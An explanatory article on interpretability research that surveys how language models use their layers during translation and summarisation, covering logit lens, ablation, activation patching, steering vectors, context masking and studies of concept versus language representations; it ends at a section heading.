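# Where language models translate and summarise across their layers, and how steering hidden activations can carry one task into another

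## Layers, hidden states and the ways of locating a task

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. By repeating this computation, a model can translate, summarise, write code and hold a conversation, all with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training). Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which pass all text through a stack of processing steps, called layers, in the same order. The open models whose internals researchers study have from 6 layers to 80 or more.

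Since the same stack of layers serves every task, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, want to know where in the stack a given task gets done. Translation and summarisation are useful to compare because translation changes a text's language while keeping its content, and summarisation drops most of the content without changing the language. Cross-lingual summarisation, which means summarising a document in a language other than its own, requires both changes. Someone who knows where a task takes shape can also try to change the output by altering the model's internal numbers at that point, without retraining the model.

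### One token's path through the stack

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Take the prompt "The French word for cheese is", after which a competent model should give "fromage" a high probability. A table called the embedding supplies a vector for each token, that is, a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. This vector is the token's first hidden state, $h_0$. Each layer then adds something to it, in two steps, as Csordás, Manning and Potts set out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025):

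$$\hat h_l = h_l + \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. At the position of "is", each head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. This brings information about "French" and "cheese" to the last token. Later positions always get a weight of zero, so they can't affect earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately.

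Because layers only ever add, the hidden state at any depth equals the embedding plus all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, $L$, an output matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$y = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_{out})$$

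The program that runs the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. A summary of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes, so a "summarisation layer" can only be a layer that contributes to the summary over many passes.

### What "the task happens at layer n" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims:

- Recognition is complete by layer n. The hidden states already carry the information about which task the prompt calls for, and later layers could manage without the instruction. Task execution, the production of the actual output, may still lie ahead.
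- The result is readable at layer n. Someone who decodes the hidden states there finds the translated word, or some other trace of the answer.
- Layer n is necessary. Without it, the model no longer performs the task.
- Layer n is a good place to intervene. A change to the hidden states there moves the output in the intended direction and leaves it fluent.

Several studies from 2026 found that the layer where information is easiest to read from a model's hidden states need not be the layer where steering works best. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) looked for the layer at which hidden states carry information about how expert the model's conversation partner is. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, read this best at layer 8. Yet injecting the corresponding difference in activations at layer 8 did not change the output, and the effect appeared only near layer 36. The corpus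 was small and the exact layers probably depend on the architecture, but the gap is large. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model, where interventions towards joy, anger and sadness worked best at layers 18, 17 and 20.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) provides a counterexample using small tasks, such as forming a past tense or naming an antonym. The layers where transplanted activations restored the task largely coincided with those where adding a task vector worked best (layers 12 to 18 in a base Llama model, for instance). These two measurements may agree because both intervene on the model, whereas a probe only reads from it.

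### Four families of method

The cheapest way to look inside is to decode a hidden state as though the model had stopped there. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

$W_U$ is the model's output matrix (the same as $W_{out}$ above, written for a vector on its right). Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, gave models five English words with their Chinese translations, followed by a sixth English word such as "book". They decoded the hidden state at every layer (leaving out the Norm step) and added up the probabilities of that word's synonyms in each of 13 languages. This gives a curve for each language from the first layer to the last. A known weakness of this method is that early layers may store information in a form that the output matrix cannot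 decode. The tuned lens therefore first passes $h_l$ through a learned correction, $A_l h_l + b_l$, trained so that the decoded distribution matches the model's final one as closely as possible. The evidence from either lens is correlational, because decoding the hidden states does not change the model's output.

Ablation takes something away. In its bluntest form it deletes a whole layer, so that the residual stream passes by unchanged:

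$$h_{l+1} := h_l$$

A gentler form replaces an activation with its average over many texts. Researchers then measure the damage, often as a rise in perplexity, a number that grows as a model assigns lower probability to the text that actually follows:

$$\Delta\text{PPL}_l = \text{PPL}_{\text{without layer } l} - \text{PPL}_{\text{full model}}$$

Masking is a related method that leaves every component in place but sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that, for example, layers above a certain depth can no longer draw on the instruction in the prompt. These methods give causal evidence about whether a component is necessary or, for masking, up to which layer the prompt is necessary. They can overstate a component's importance, since deleting it may do harm merely because later layers receive input unlike anything in training. They can also understate it, since a deletion may do little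 harm when other components supply the same information.

Activation patching needs two runs. A clean prompt leads to the right answer and a corrupted prompt does not. The experimenter transplants one activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and checks whether the right answer becomes more likely. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, score a component $l$ by

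$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde c,\ a^{(l)}(\tilde c) \leftarrow \bar a^{(l)}(c)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde c)$$

where $c$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde c$ the corrupted one, $y$ the correct next token and $\bar a^{(l)}(c)$ the component's average activation over clean prompts. For single words, a clean prompt might list "Green → Vert, Red → Rouge, Yellow →", with "Jaune" as the answer. A corrupted version gives the examples in assorted other languages, so the model has no way to tell that French is wanted. If patching one attention head brings "Jaune" back, that head carries information about the target language. The evidence is again causal, and more specific than a deletion gives, because everything except the chosen difference stays constant. It is also only as good as the choice of corrupted prompt.

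The remaining approach compares a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. For any quantity $m$ that one can measure layer by layer, the comparison is

$$\Delta m(l) = m_{\text{tuned}}(l) - m_{\text{base}}(l)$$

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) located the depth at which layers switch from mostly erasing what the residual stream holds to mostly reinforcing it. For example, they found no difference on school arithmetic between Qwen2.5-14B and a version trained to reason at length, with the switch at layer 30 of 48 in both. When a comparison does find a large difference at a layer, this doesn't show that the difference originated there, because training altered the whole stack and the layer may only be passing on a change from an earlier one. Patching both models avoids this problem. *Encoded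 but Not Decoded* (2026) used patching on a sentence-syntax task and found the strongest effect at the same layer as the best probe in base models, but ten layers after the best probe in instruction-tuned models.

### Steering

The same tools that locate a task can also change what the model does. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ has the same number of dimensions as the hidden state, and the steering coefficient $\alpha$ scales it. Usually $v$ is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that show some property and on texts that lack it, average the hidden states at one layer over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Lasnier and colleagues instead use the average output of selected attention heads on example translations, without subtracting anything. Neither method changes the weights,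 and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model.

The technique took its present form in 2022 and 2023. Subramani and colleagues (2022) showed that a suitable vector could make a frozen model write out a chosen sentence almost word for word, but they had to find each vector by gradient descent, which takes a lot of computation. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with a subtraction. They ran the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", took the difference between the hidden states at one layer, and added it, scaled, to the hidden states of an unrelated prompt. Independently, Li and colleagues used probes to find attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then shifted those activations towards the ones associated with true statements. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues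 published a wider set of such methods under the name "representation engineering".

Early steering experiments already showed that the choice of layer matters. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the effect was present at the bottom layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined. At the peak, over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. In another experiment, on the older open model OPT, a steering vector cut measured toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a score for disfluent text from 8.9 to 13.8. Researchers still disagree about how reliable steering is in general.

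### Scoring the output

Any claim that an intervention improved or ruined a translation depends on a metric. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, penalises outputs that are too short, and runs from 0 to 100. ROUGE measures similar overlap for summaries, but puts more emphasis on how much of the reference's wording appears in the summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts adjacent pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. G-Eval uses another language model to grade the text from 1 to 5 on criteria such as coherence or relevance.

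Output in the wrong language scores close to zero on overlap metrics such as BLEU, however faithful its content, so a low score alone cannot show whether the model used the wrong language or got the meaning wrong. Lasnier and colleagues therefore add an automatic language identifier and MetricX-24, a neural metric that runs from 0 to 25, with higher scores meaning more errors.

### How models use their depth

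Researchers have also tried to describe what layers at different depths do in general, across tasks. Later work most often starts from the account that Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was the first layer, whose deletion made predictions collapse. Based on these results and further measurements, they proposed four "stages of inference".

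| Stage | Depth | What the layers do | Observable signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First layers | Join word fragments and neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion or swapping does severe damage; heads attend to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features of meaning from context | Probes improve quickly; the logit lens shows little progress towards the answer |
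| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Convert features into candidate next tokens, with many components contributing | MLPs matter more; neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and candidates that no longer fit | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, with stages that can overlap and have fuzzy boundaries. Their measurements average over many tokens, so any particular kind of token may follow a different pattern.

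Later work has described some stages more exactly than others, and detokenisation most exactly of all. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2-7B normally handles as one token and split them into two, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They then patched components between a split that the model reassembled well and one that it did not. When the two splits differed in their first fragment, patching the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. When the splits shared that fragment, patching the attention output closed 1% and patching the MLP closed 53%. So attention brings over a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the later one. Across twelve models, all tested only on English words, this process took place within the first 6 to 30% of layers.

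Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose a marker for the middle layers that can be measured in the hidden states. At some early layer, the hidden state of the text's first token grows to at least a thousand times its usual size. Attention heads then concentrate on that token, which nearly stops the exchange of information between positions, and the hidden states collapse into a few dominant directions. On this account, models mix information over roughly the first 20% of their depth, compress it until about 85%, and refine the output in the remaining layers. In Llama 3 8B, removing the MLP update that creates the oversized state eliminated both the concentrated attention and the compression, which is evidence that the update causes them. However, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found no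 consistent compression in models that run the same block of layers several times.

Researchers disagree most about the upper half of the layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected the computation for later tokens, though it did affect the prediction for the current one. They conclude that these layers refine a prediction the model has already begun to form and compute little that it will reuse. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, reach a compatible view by decoding the model's guesses at intermediate layers. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top-ranked guesses were among the ten most common tokens in the language, and about 80% of those guesses had changed by the final layer.

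Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state from a question about sentiment, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and patched it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but past a transition around the middle of the stack it answered "positive" or "negative", though neither was an option. By then the hidden state included the form of the answer, so patching transferred that form to the multiple-choice question.

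*Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, a 2026 study, found that deleting a later layer raised perplexity more than deleting an earlier one, leaving aside the first layer. This held in both a model of the usual design and the study's own variant. The conflict with Csordás and colleagues over whether late layers are dispensable is probably smaller than it looks, because perplexity measures the prediction made at each token, and they too found that late layers matter for that prediction.

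A low measured depth also does not necessarily mean that a model wastes most of its layers. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) used the similarity between hidden states to compute how many distinct states a model passes through. The models with at least 7 billion parameters, which had 32 to 64 layers, scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues also prove that even a model whose $L$ layers all wrote completely unrelated updates of equal size would score only $2L/(L+1)$, which is less than 2, because hidden states accumulate and each one contains its predecessors.

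Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper Qwen model and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, a good reason to give locations as percentages. Hu and colleagues found the turning point at a fairly constant fraction of depth in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. However, the fraction depends heavily on the measure used, so comparisons between models need care. In Qwen2.5-14B, on the same arithmetic problems, the switch from erasing to reinforcing came at 65% of depth, the logit lens prediction was halfway to the final prediction at 85%, and its top five candidates began to overlap substantially with the final five only at 96%. In the smallest reasoning-trained model, the halfway rule gave layer 1 on school arithmetic but layers 20 and 24 on the other two test sets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability.

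## Hiding the prompt from later layers to find where translation is recognised

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt with no change to its weights. Given five example translations and a new sentence, the model must work out that it should translate, and into which language, before it can translate the sentence. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where Does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models?*, appear to have made the first direct attempt to find the depth at which a prompted model has recognised the task. They hid the prompt from the upper layers and checked whether the model still translated.

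The paper first tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLOOM 3B, and Llama 7B with its chat version, all released between 2021 and 2023. These models are old now and were small even when they were released. A later version of the paper adds Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024.

### How context masking works

Each full prompt had an instruction ("Translate from English to French"), five example pairs and the sentence to translate. Sia and colleagues marked source sentences with "Q:" and translations with "A:". They avoided labels such as "English:" and "French:" because those labels alone were enough for the Llama models to translate.

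Inside an attention head, position $i$ draws on an earlier position $j$ with the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m(j,u)\right), \qquad m(j,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if token } j \text{ is not in } u \\ -\infty & \text{if token } j \text{ is in } u \end{cases}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head computes from the hidden states at the two positions, $d_k$ is their dimension, and $u$ is the set of tokens to hide. Without $m$, this is the ordinary attention formula. The softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of zero.

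The experimenter picks a layer $n$, applies the mask in that layer and all layers above it, has the model translate a test set, and records the BLEU score. The experimenter then raises $n$ by one and repeats the procedure. If translation fails with the mask starting at layer $n$, the hidden states of the source sentence don't yet carry enough information about the task. The task recognition point is the lowest $n$ at which the score comes close to the model's score without the mask.

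Sia and colleagues ran this with three variants of the prompt, to separate the role of the instruction from that of the examples:

| Variant | Instruction | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Absent | Hidden from layer $n$ upwards |
| Instruction visible | Visible at every layer | Hidden from layer $n$ upwards |
| Both hidden | Hidden from layer $n$ upwards | Hidden from layer $n$ upwards |

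The layers below $n$ have access to the whole prompt for every new token of the translation. So the method measures how deep into a single pass the model still needs the prompt. It doesn't show that the model identifies the task once, at the first token, and retains that information for the rest of the translation.

### Three phases, and a plateau in the middle or later

The test sentences were in English and French and came from FLORES, a collection of parallel sentences. In all four models, BLEU stayed close to zero when the mask started in the lowest layers, and giving one more layer access to the prompt made little difference. As the mask's starting layer moved up, BLEU rose steeply around the middle of the stack, with jumps of over 20 points, then levelled off near the unmasked score well before the last layer.

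The plateau began at these layers:

| Model | Layers in the model | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 | about 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 | 15–20 |
| Llama 7B and its chat version | 32 | about 18 | about 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version | 32 | about 16 | about 13 |

The paper gives GPT-Neo and BLOOM a single figure for both translation directions. All the figures are approximate readings from curves, and another passage in the paper places the Llama plateau at layers 13 to 15. The models recovered at lower layers when translating into English than when translating out of it. Sia and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English in the training data. They could not explain the differences between models, and neither size nor architecture accounts for them.

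Instruction tuning did not noticeably move the plateau. It mainly improved the chat model's score when the mask started at a low layer and the instruction stayed visible. GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored almost zero with an instruction but no examples. When they did have examples, a visible instruction still helped them reach their normal score with the examples hidden from a lower layer. The number of examples had little effect on where the plateau began in these two models.

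The upper layers still use the source sentence after they no longer need the instruction and examples. Sia and colleagues showed this with a control that hid the entire input from layer $n$ upwards and left visible only the translation produced so far. Scores recovered only when the masking began at a much later layer, and GPT-Neo and Llama never returned to a comparable score. The plateau therefore can't be explained by the upper layers hardly needing to attend to any of the input. This is good evidence that task recognition is separate from task execution, at least for these models and this language pair.

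### The later version of the paper

*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh), the version presented at NeurIPS in 2024, replaced Llama 7B with Llama 3.1 8B in the main translation experiments. It also repeated every run with five random sets of examples, which helps guard against models' sensitivity to the examples they get. The three phases appeared again, and the steep rise accounted for more than 80% of the score the model could reach.

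The control gave a somewhat different result in Llama 3.1, the newer model. When Sia and colleagues hid the source sentence, the score again recovered much later and more slowly than when they hid the instruction and examples, but it often recovered a few layers before the top. Llama 3.1 may therefore have a short final stretch of layers that needs neither the source sentence nor the instruction and examples. The effect was much weaker in GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

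The later version also tests code generation, in which a model must write a working program from a description. StarCoder2, a model specialised in code, reached its plateau at layer 19 in the 3B model and layers 20 to 23 in the 7B model. Llama 2, which was poor at the task, improved only gradually as the mask moved up. Sia and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble detecting recognition when a model recognises a task but does it badly, because it infers recognition from the quality of the output.

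The evidence for translation is still narrow. A smaller experiment on English and Portuguese gave nearly the same curves, but both language pairs consist of high-resource European languages, and neither experiment shows where a model recognises a request to translate into a low-resource language.

### Savings in computation and fine-tuning

If no layer above the recognition point uses the examples, the model can stop processing them there. This saves their MLP steps as well as their attention steps. Sia and colleagues estimate the saving as

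$$\text{saving} \approx \frac{L - r}{L} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $r$ the layer at which the model can drop the examples and $k$ the number of examples. The second fraction is the examples' share of the text, if each is about as long as the passage to translate. For a 32-layer Llama with five examples and $r = 14$, this gives 18/32 × 5/6, or 47%, which the first version rounds to about 45%. (The later version gives 45% in its abstract and 50% in the main text.) With $r = 18$, the plateau that the first version reports for Llama from English to French, the same formula gives only 36%. It also leaves out the tokens of the translation itself, so the real saving would be smaller for long outputs.

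Sia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo and BLOOM with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices. They added these matrices to one layer at a time and trained them on 800 sentence pairs without instructions. Training worked best in early to middle layers, often near the start of the steep rise, and training a late layer helped much less when translating from English to French. Since 800 pairs are far too few to teach a model French, the training presumably taught it when to translate. This would fit the idea that the model must recognise the task before its upper layers can carry it out.

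The later version repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 and also tried it with 400 pairs. From English to French, no layer then learned to translate. From French to English, success was concentrated around layers 10 to 15. Sia and colleagues describe this range as just before the recognition point, but they put that point at layer 13 for this direction, which is inside the range. They warn that the result applies to very light fine-tuning and may not hold for training on large datasets.

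### Switching off attention in one layer at a time

Context masking cuts off part of the prompt in many layers at once. In a second experiment, Sia and colleagues removed all attention from a single layer and left the rest of the model intact. In the notation used earlier, layer $j$ then computes

$$h_{j+1} = h_j + \text{MLP}_j(\text{Norm}(h_j))$$

For Llama from English to French, the score dipped with removal at around layers 15 to 18, where much of the steep rise had taken place. GPT-Neo's score dropped far more, across around layers 10 to 15. BLOOM was more robust. Removal in later layers did little damage, with scores close to normal from layer 15 in GPT-Neo, layer 20 in Llama and layer 26 in BLOOM.

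The two experiments do not fully agree. Removing the attention step from almost any single layer from 15 upwards did little harm to GPT-Neo's translation, yet the model kept benefiting from access to the prompt until about layer 25. Several layers in between can probably pick up the same information, so no single one is necessary.

The appendix has sample translations that show how the models failed. In one series, GPT-Neo had an instruction but no examples, probably with the more explicit language labels, since it could not translate from an instruction with the neutral ones. Without attention in layer 10 or 11, it copied an English sentence about birds that resemble dinosaurs. Without attention in layer 13, it wrote good French with the wrong content ("But there are many things that I don't understand"). Removing attention from layer 20 made it copy the English again, though on average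 such late layers were not needed. In BLOOM without examples, the lower averages came from 40 to 50% of sentences scoring below 5 BLEU, where the model had failed to translate at all.

Sia and colleagues also trained a switch for every attention head in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, with a penalty for leaving heads on. They could turn off only about 10% of the heads, so they found no small set that specialised in translation. Lasnier and colleagues, however, have since set out to link translation from examples to specific heads.

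Models can also compensate for a missing layer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is removed, another changes its output to make up for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, confirmed the same for single attention heads across several model families. The compensation was incomplete, but it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes exceeded the original effect. A late layer may therefore contribute to translation even if the model can translate without it.

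### Dispensable attention and idle layers

In the last third of the stack, the model could still translate without one layer's transfer of information between positions. That layer's MLP still ran, as the equation above shows, so the layer could transform what the current position already held. The experiment therefore can't show that the last third has nothing left to do in translation.

Other measurements suggest that attention and MLPs do indeed part ways in the upper layers. He and colleagues (2024), whose method *GatePrune* (2025) sets out, scored each step by how far it turns the hidden state:

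$$\text{Imp} = 1 - \cos(x,\ x + \text{output of the step})$$

A score near zero means that the hidden state keeps almost the same direction. In many middle and late layers, attention scored far lower than the MLP. Csordás and colleagues found the same imbalance in Llama 3.1 70B, where the contribution of attention falls especially sharply around the middle. A change of direction isn't necessarily useful, so this imbalance alone doesn't prove that the late MLPs matter. But as mentioned earlier, skipping an entire late layer, including its MLP, harmed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one.

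Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) ran the closest parallel to the translation experiments in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. They switched off attention in every layer from a chosen depth upwards but left the MLPs running, which is much harsher than removing attention from one layer. The results depended on the task. Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B still named capital cities about as well as before when roughly the top 30% of layers had no attention. On single-digit arithmetic, a model trained for mathematics fell to chance regardless of the depth at which attention was switched off.

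Summarising news articles was in between. Llama 2 and Mistral wrote clearly worse summaries without attention in their upper layers. However, when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the hidden states of all previous tokens at layer 20 and let the upper layers attend to those, Llama 2 did as well as the intact model. Its upper layers still needed to read the earlier text, but that text needed no further processing beyond layer 20. Part of the damage from removing attention may simply be because the upper layers lose access to the summary so far as well as the article. The translation control left the generated words visible, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

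Research on making models faster has also found that much attention is dispensable. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that removing a third of the attention layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered its average benchmark performance by 1.8%, and that the deeper layers were the safest to remove. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports the same 1.8% loss for Llama 3 70B, with a 43.4% gain in speed. However, *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that removing the first attention layer of Llama 2-7B damaged text prediction up to 7.9 times as much as removing a later one.

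These results make it more plausible that newer models can also translate without attention in their later layers, but they are not a test of it. The newest model with published context-masking results for translation appears to be Llama 3.1 8B. It is not known whether today's much larger models recognise the task at a similar relative depth.

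## Reading the intermediate layers as words during translation

Context masking shows only how long a model needs its prompt. The logit lens gives a partial view of what the hidden states hold in the meantime, by decoding each state as if the model had stopped at that layer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the three Llama 2 models as they translated single words. On average, the English word became readable well before the word in the target language, even though the prompts contained no English.

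### The detour through English

A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. The correct continuation is "花". Many tokens belong to several languages at once ("an" is common in English, French and German), so Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. At each layer $l$ they could then read off two probabilities:

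$$P_l(\text{Chinese}) = P(t_{\text{zh}} \mid h_l), \qquad P_l(\text{English}) = P(t_{\text{en}} \mid h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, $t_{\text{zh}}$ is the correct Chinese token and $t_{\text{en}}$ is its English equivalent. The probabilities of these two tokens needn't add up to one, because the other tokens in the vocabulary also have some probability.

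Across 353 prompts with German, French and Russian source words, neither word received noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it, and shot up in the last five layers. This happened in all three model sizes, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. In the largest one, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

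| Layers of Llama 2 70B | Entropy of the decoded distribution | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. With 32,000 tokens it can't exceed about 15 bits, so a value of 14 means the lens decodes almost nothing.

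The same pattern appeared when the model filled a gap in a sentence. When it only had to repeat a word, English still came first in most languages, but Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suspect the model's vocabulary is the cause. All the Chinese words had a token of their own, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and the detour through English seemed weaker where such tokens existed.

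It would be easy to conclude that Llama 2 translates French into English and then English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues are more cautious, because of the quantity in the third column. Token energy measures how much of a hidden state bears on the immediate choice of the next word:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat W h\|^2 / \|h\|^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat W \hat W^\top\|_F^2}$$

$\hat W$ is the output matrix with each token's vector scaled to length one, and $v$ is the number of tokens. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors. The denominator is the same average over all pairs of token vectors, so a typical token would score about 100%. While English was ahead, most of the hidden state therefore pointed in directions that hardly affect the next word.

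Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because English made up about 90% of the training text. The last layers then move the concept towards the target language. If so, English serves as a pivot for meaning, and the model need not form the English word. The measurements are consistent with this proposal but do not test it, because the lens reads the model's activations without changing them.

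### Changing the concept and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) followed up with activation patching. If concept and language are separate inside the model, it should be possible to change one without changing the other.

One of their patches on Llama 2-7B went as follows. A source prompt, with five worked examples, asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, so the answer is "libro". A target prompt of the same form asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Both end in an opening quotation mark, and the answer comes next. The experimenter runs the source prompt and copies the hidden state at this last position after layer $j$. During the run on the target prompt, the copy replaces the hidden state at the same place:

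$$h^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(\text{target}) \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(\text{source})$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. Every other position still holds the target prompt's own hidden states, so the upper layers can still look up the French word for "lemon" and the Chinese examples. Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, the result depended on the layer of the patch:

| Layer of the patch | Most probable output |
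|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian ("libro") |

A patch in the lowest layers changes nothing, because the model hasn't yet retrieved the language or the word from the prompt. From layer 12, the copied state specifies that the answer should be in Italian, and later layers don't overwrite this, though they still retrieve the concept "lemon" from the patched prompt. About five layers later, the copied state also contains the concept "book". Llama 2 therefore determines the output language before the concept, at least at this position.

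To obtain "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues overwrote the hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated, from layer $j$ to the top, and left the final position unpatched. With $j$ anywhere from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese for "book". With a higher $j$, the patch came too late because information about "lemon" had already reached the final position.

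This still leaves open that the model stores a specifically German "book" and has separate machinery for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states for one concept over five prompts, with source words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

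and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more probable than a single-language patch did. Averaging over five different sets of examples in one language pair brought no such gain, so the benefit came from the variety of languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2-7B could even write a definition of the concept from an averaged state, about as well as when it was given the word itself.

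The experiment is good evidence against a separate store of concepts for each language, but weaker evidence against English as the common format. If the model turned all five source words into something like the English "book", averaging would be just as harmless and would reduce noise in the same way.

### Whether language or content comes first

The evidence that the two steps can be separated is stronger than the evidence for their order. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the range of layers that produced "lemon" in Italian was less distinct, which Dumas and colleagues take as a sign that the steps overlap more. They also note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

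In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied whole sentences rather than single words, mainly in a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied a state from a good translation of an unrelated sentence.

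When the good run was a translation into English, a patch at layer 16 switched the output to English. It raised the score against the English reference by 28.5 points on chrF++, a metric of overlapping characters and words, compared with 8.0 points for a patch at layer 15. The unrelated sentence had the same effect (28.5 and 7.8 points), so the patch transferred the language but not the content. Content transferred one layer later, when the matching state raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a text from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the unrelated state left it near chance. A target language other than English was settled only around layer 24.

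Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first defaults to English, then fills in the content, and only later commits to the final language. They report the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, at different depths. However, the patches that produced English came from prompts that asked for English. On their own, they show that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for another language, which is slightly weaker evidence than "default" implies. Qian and Scherrer also cite logit-lens results, but the objections below apply to those.

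In Llama 2, by contrast, Italian replaced Chinese before the concept appeared. The two studies used different models, and one tested single nouns while the other tested sentences, with some pairs of target languages as similar as Norwegian and Swedish. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

### Late layers convert words and recalled facts alike

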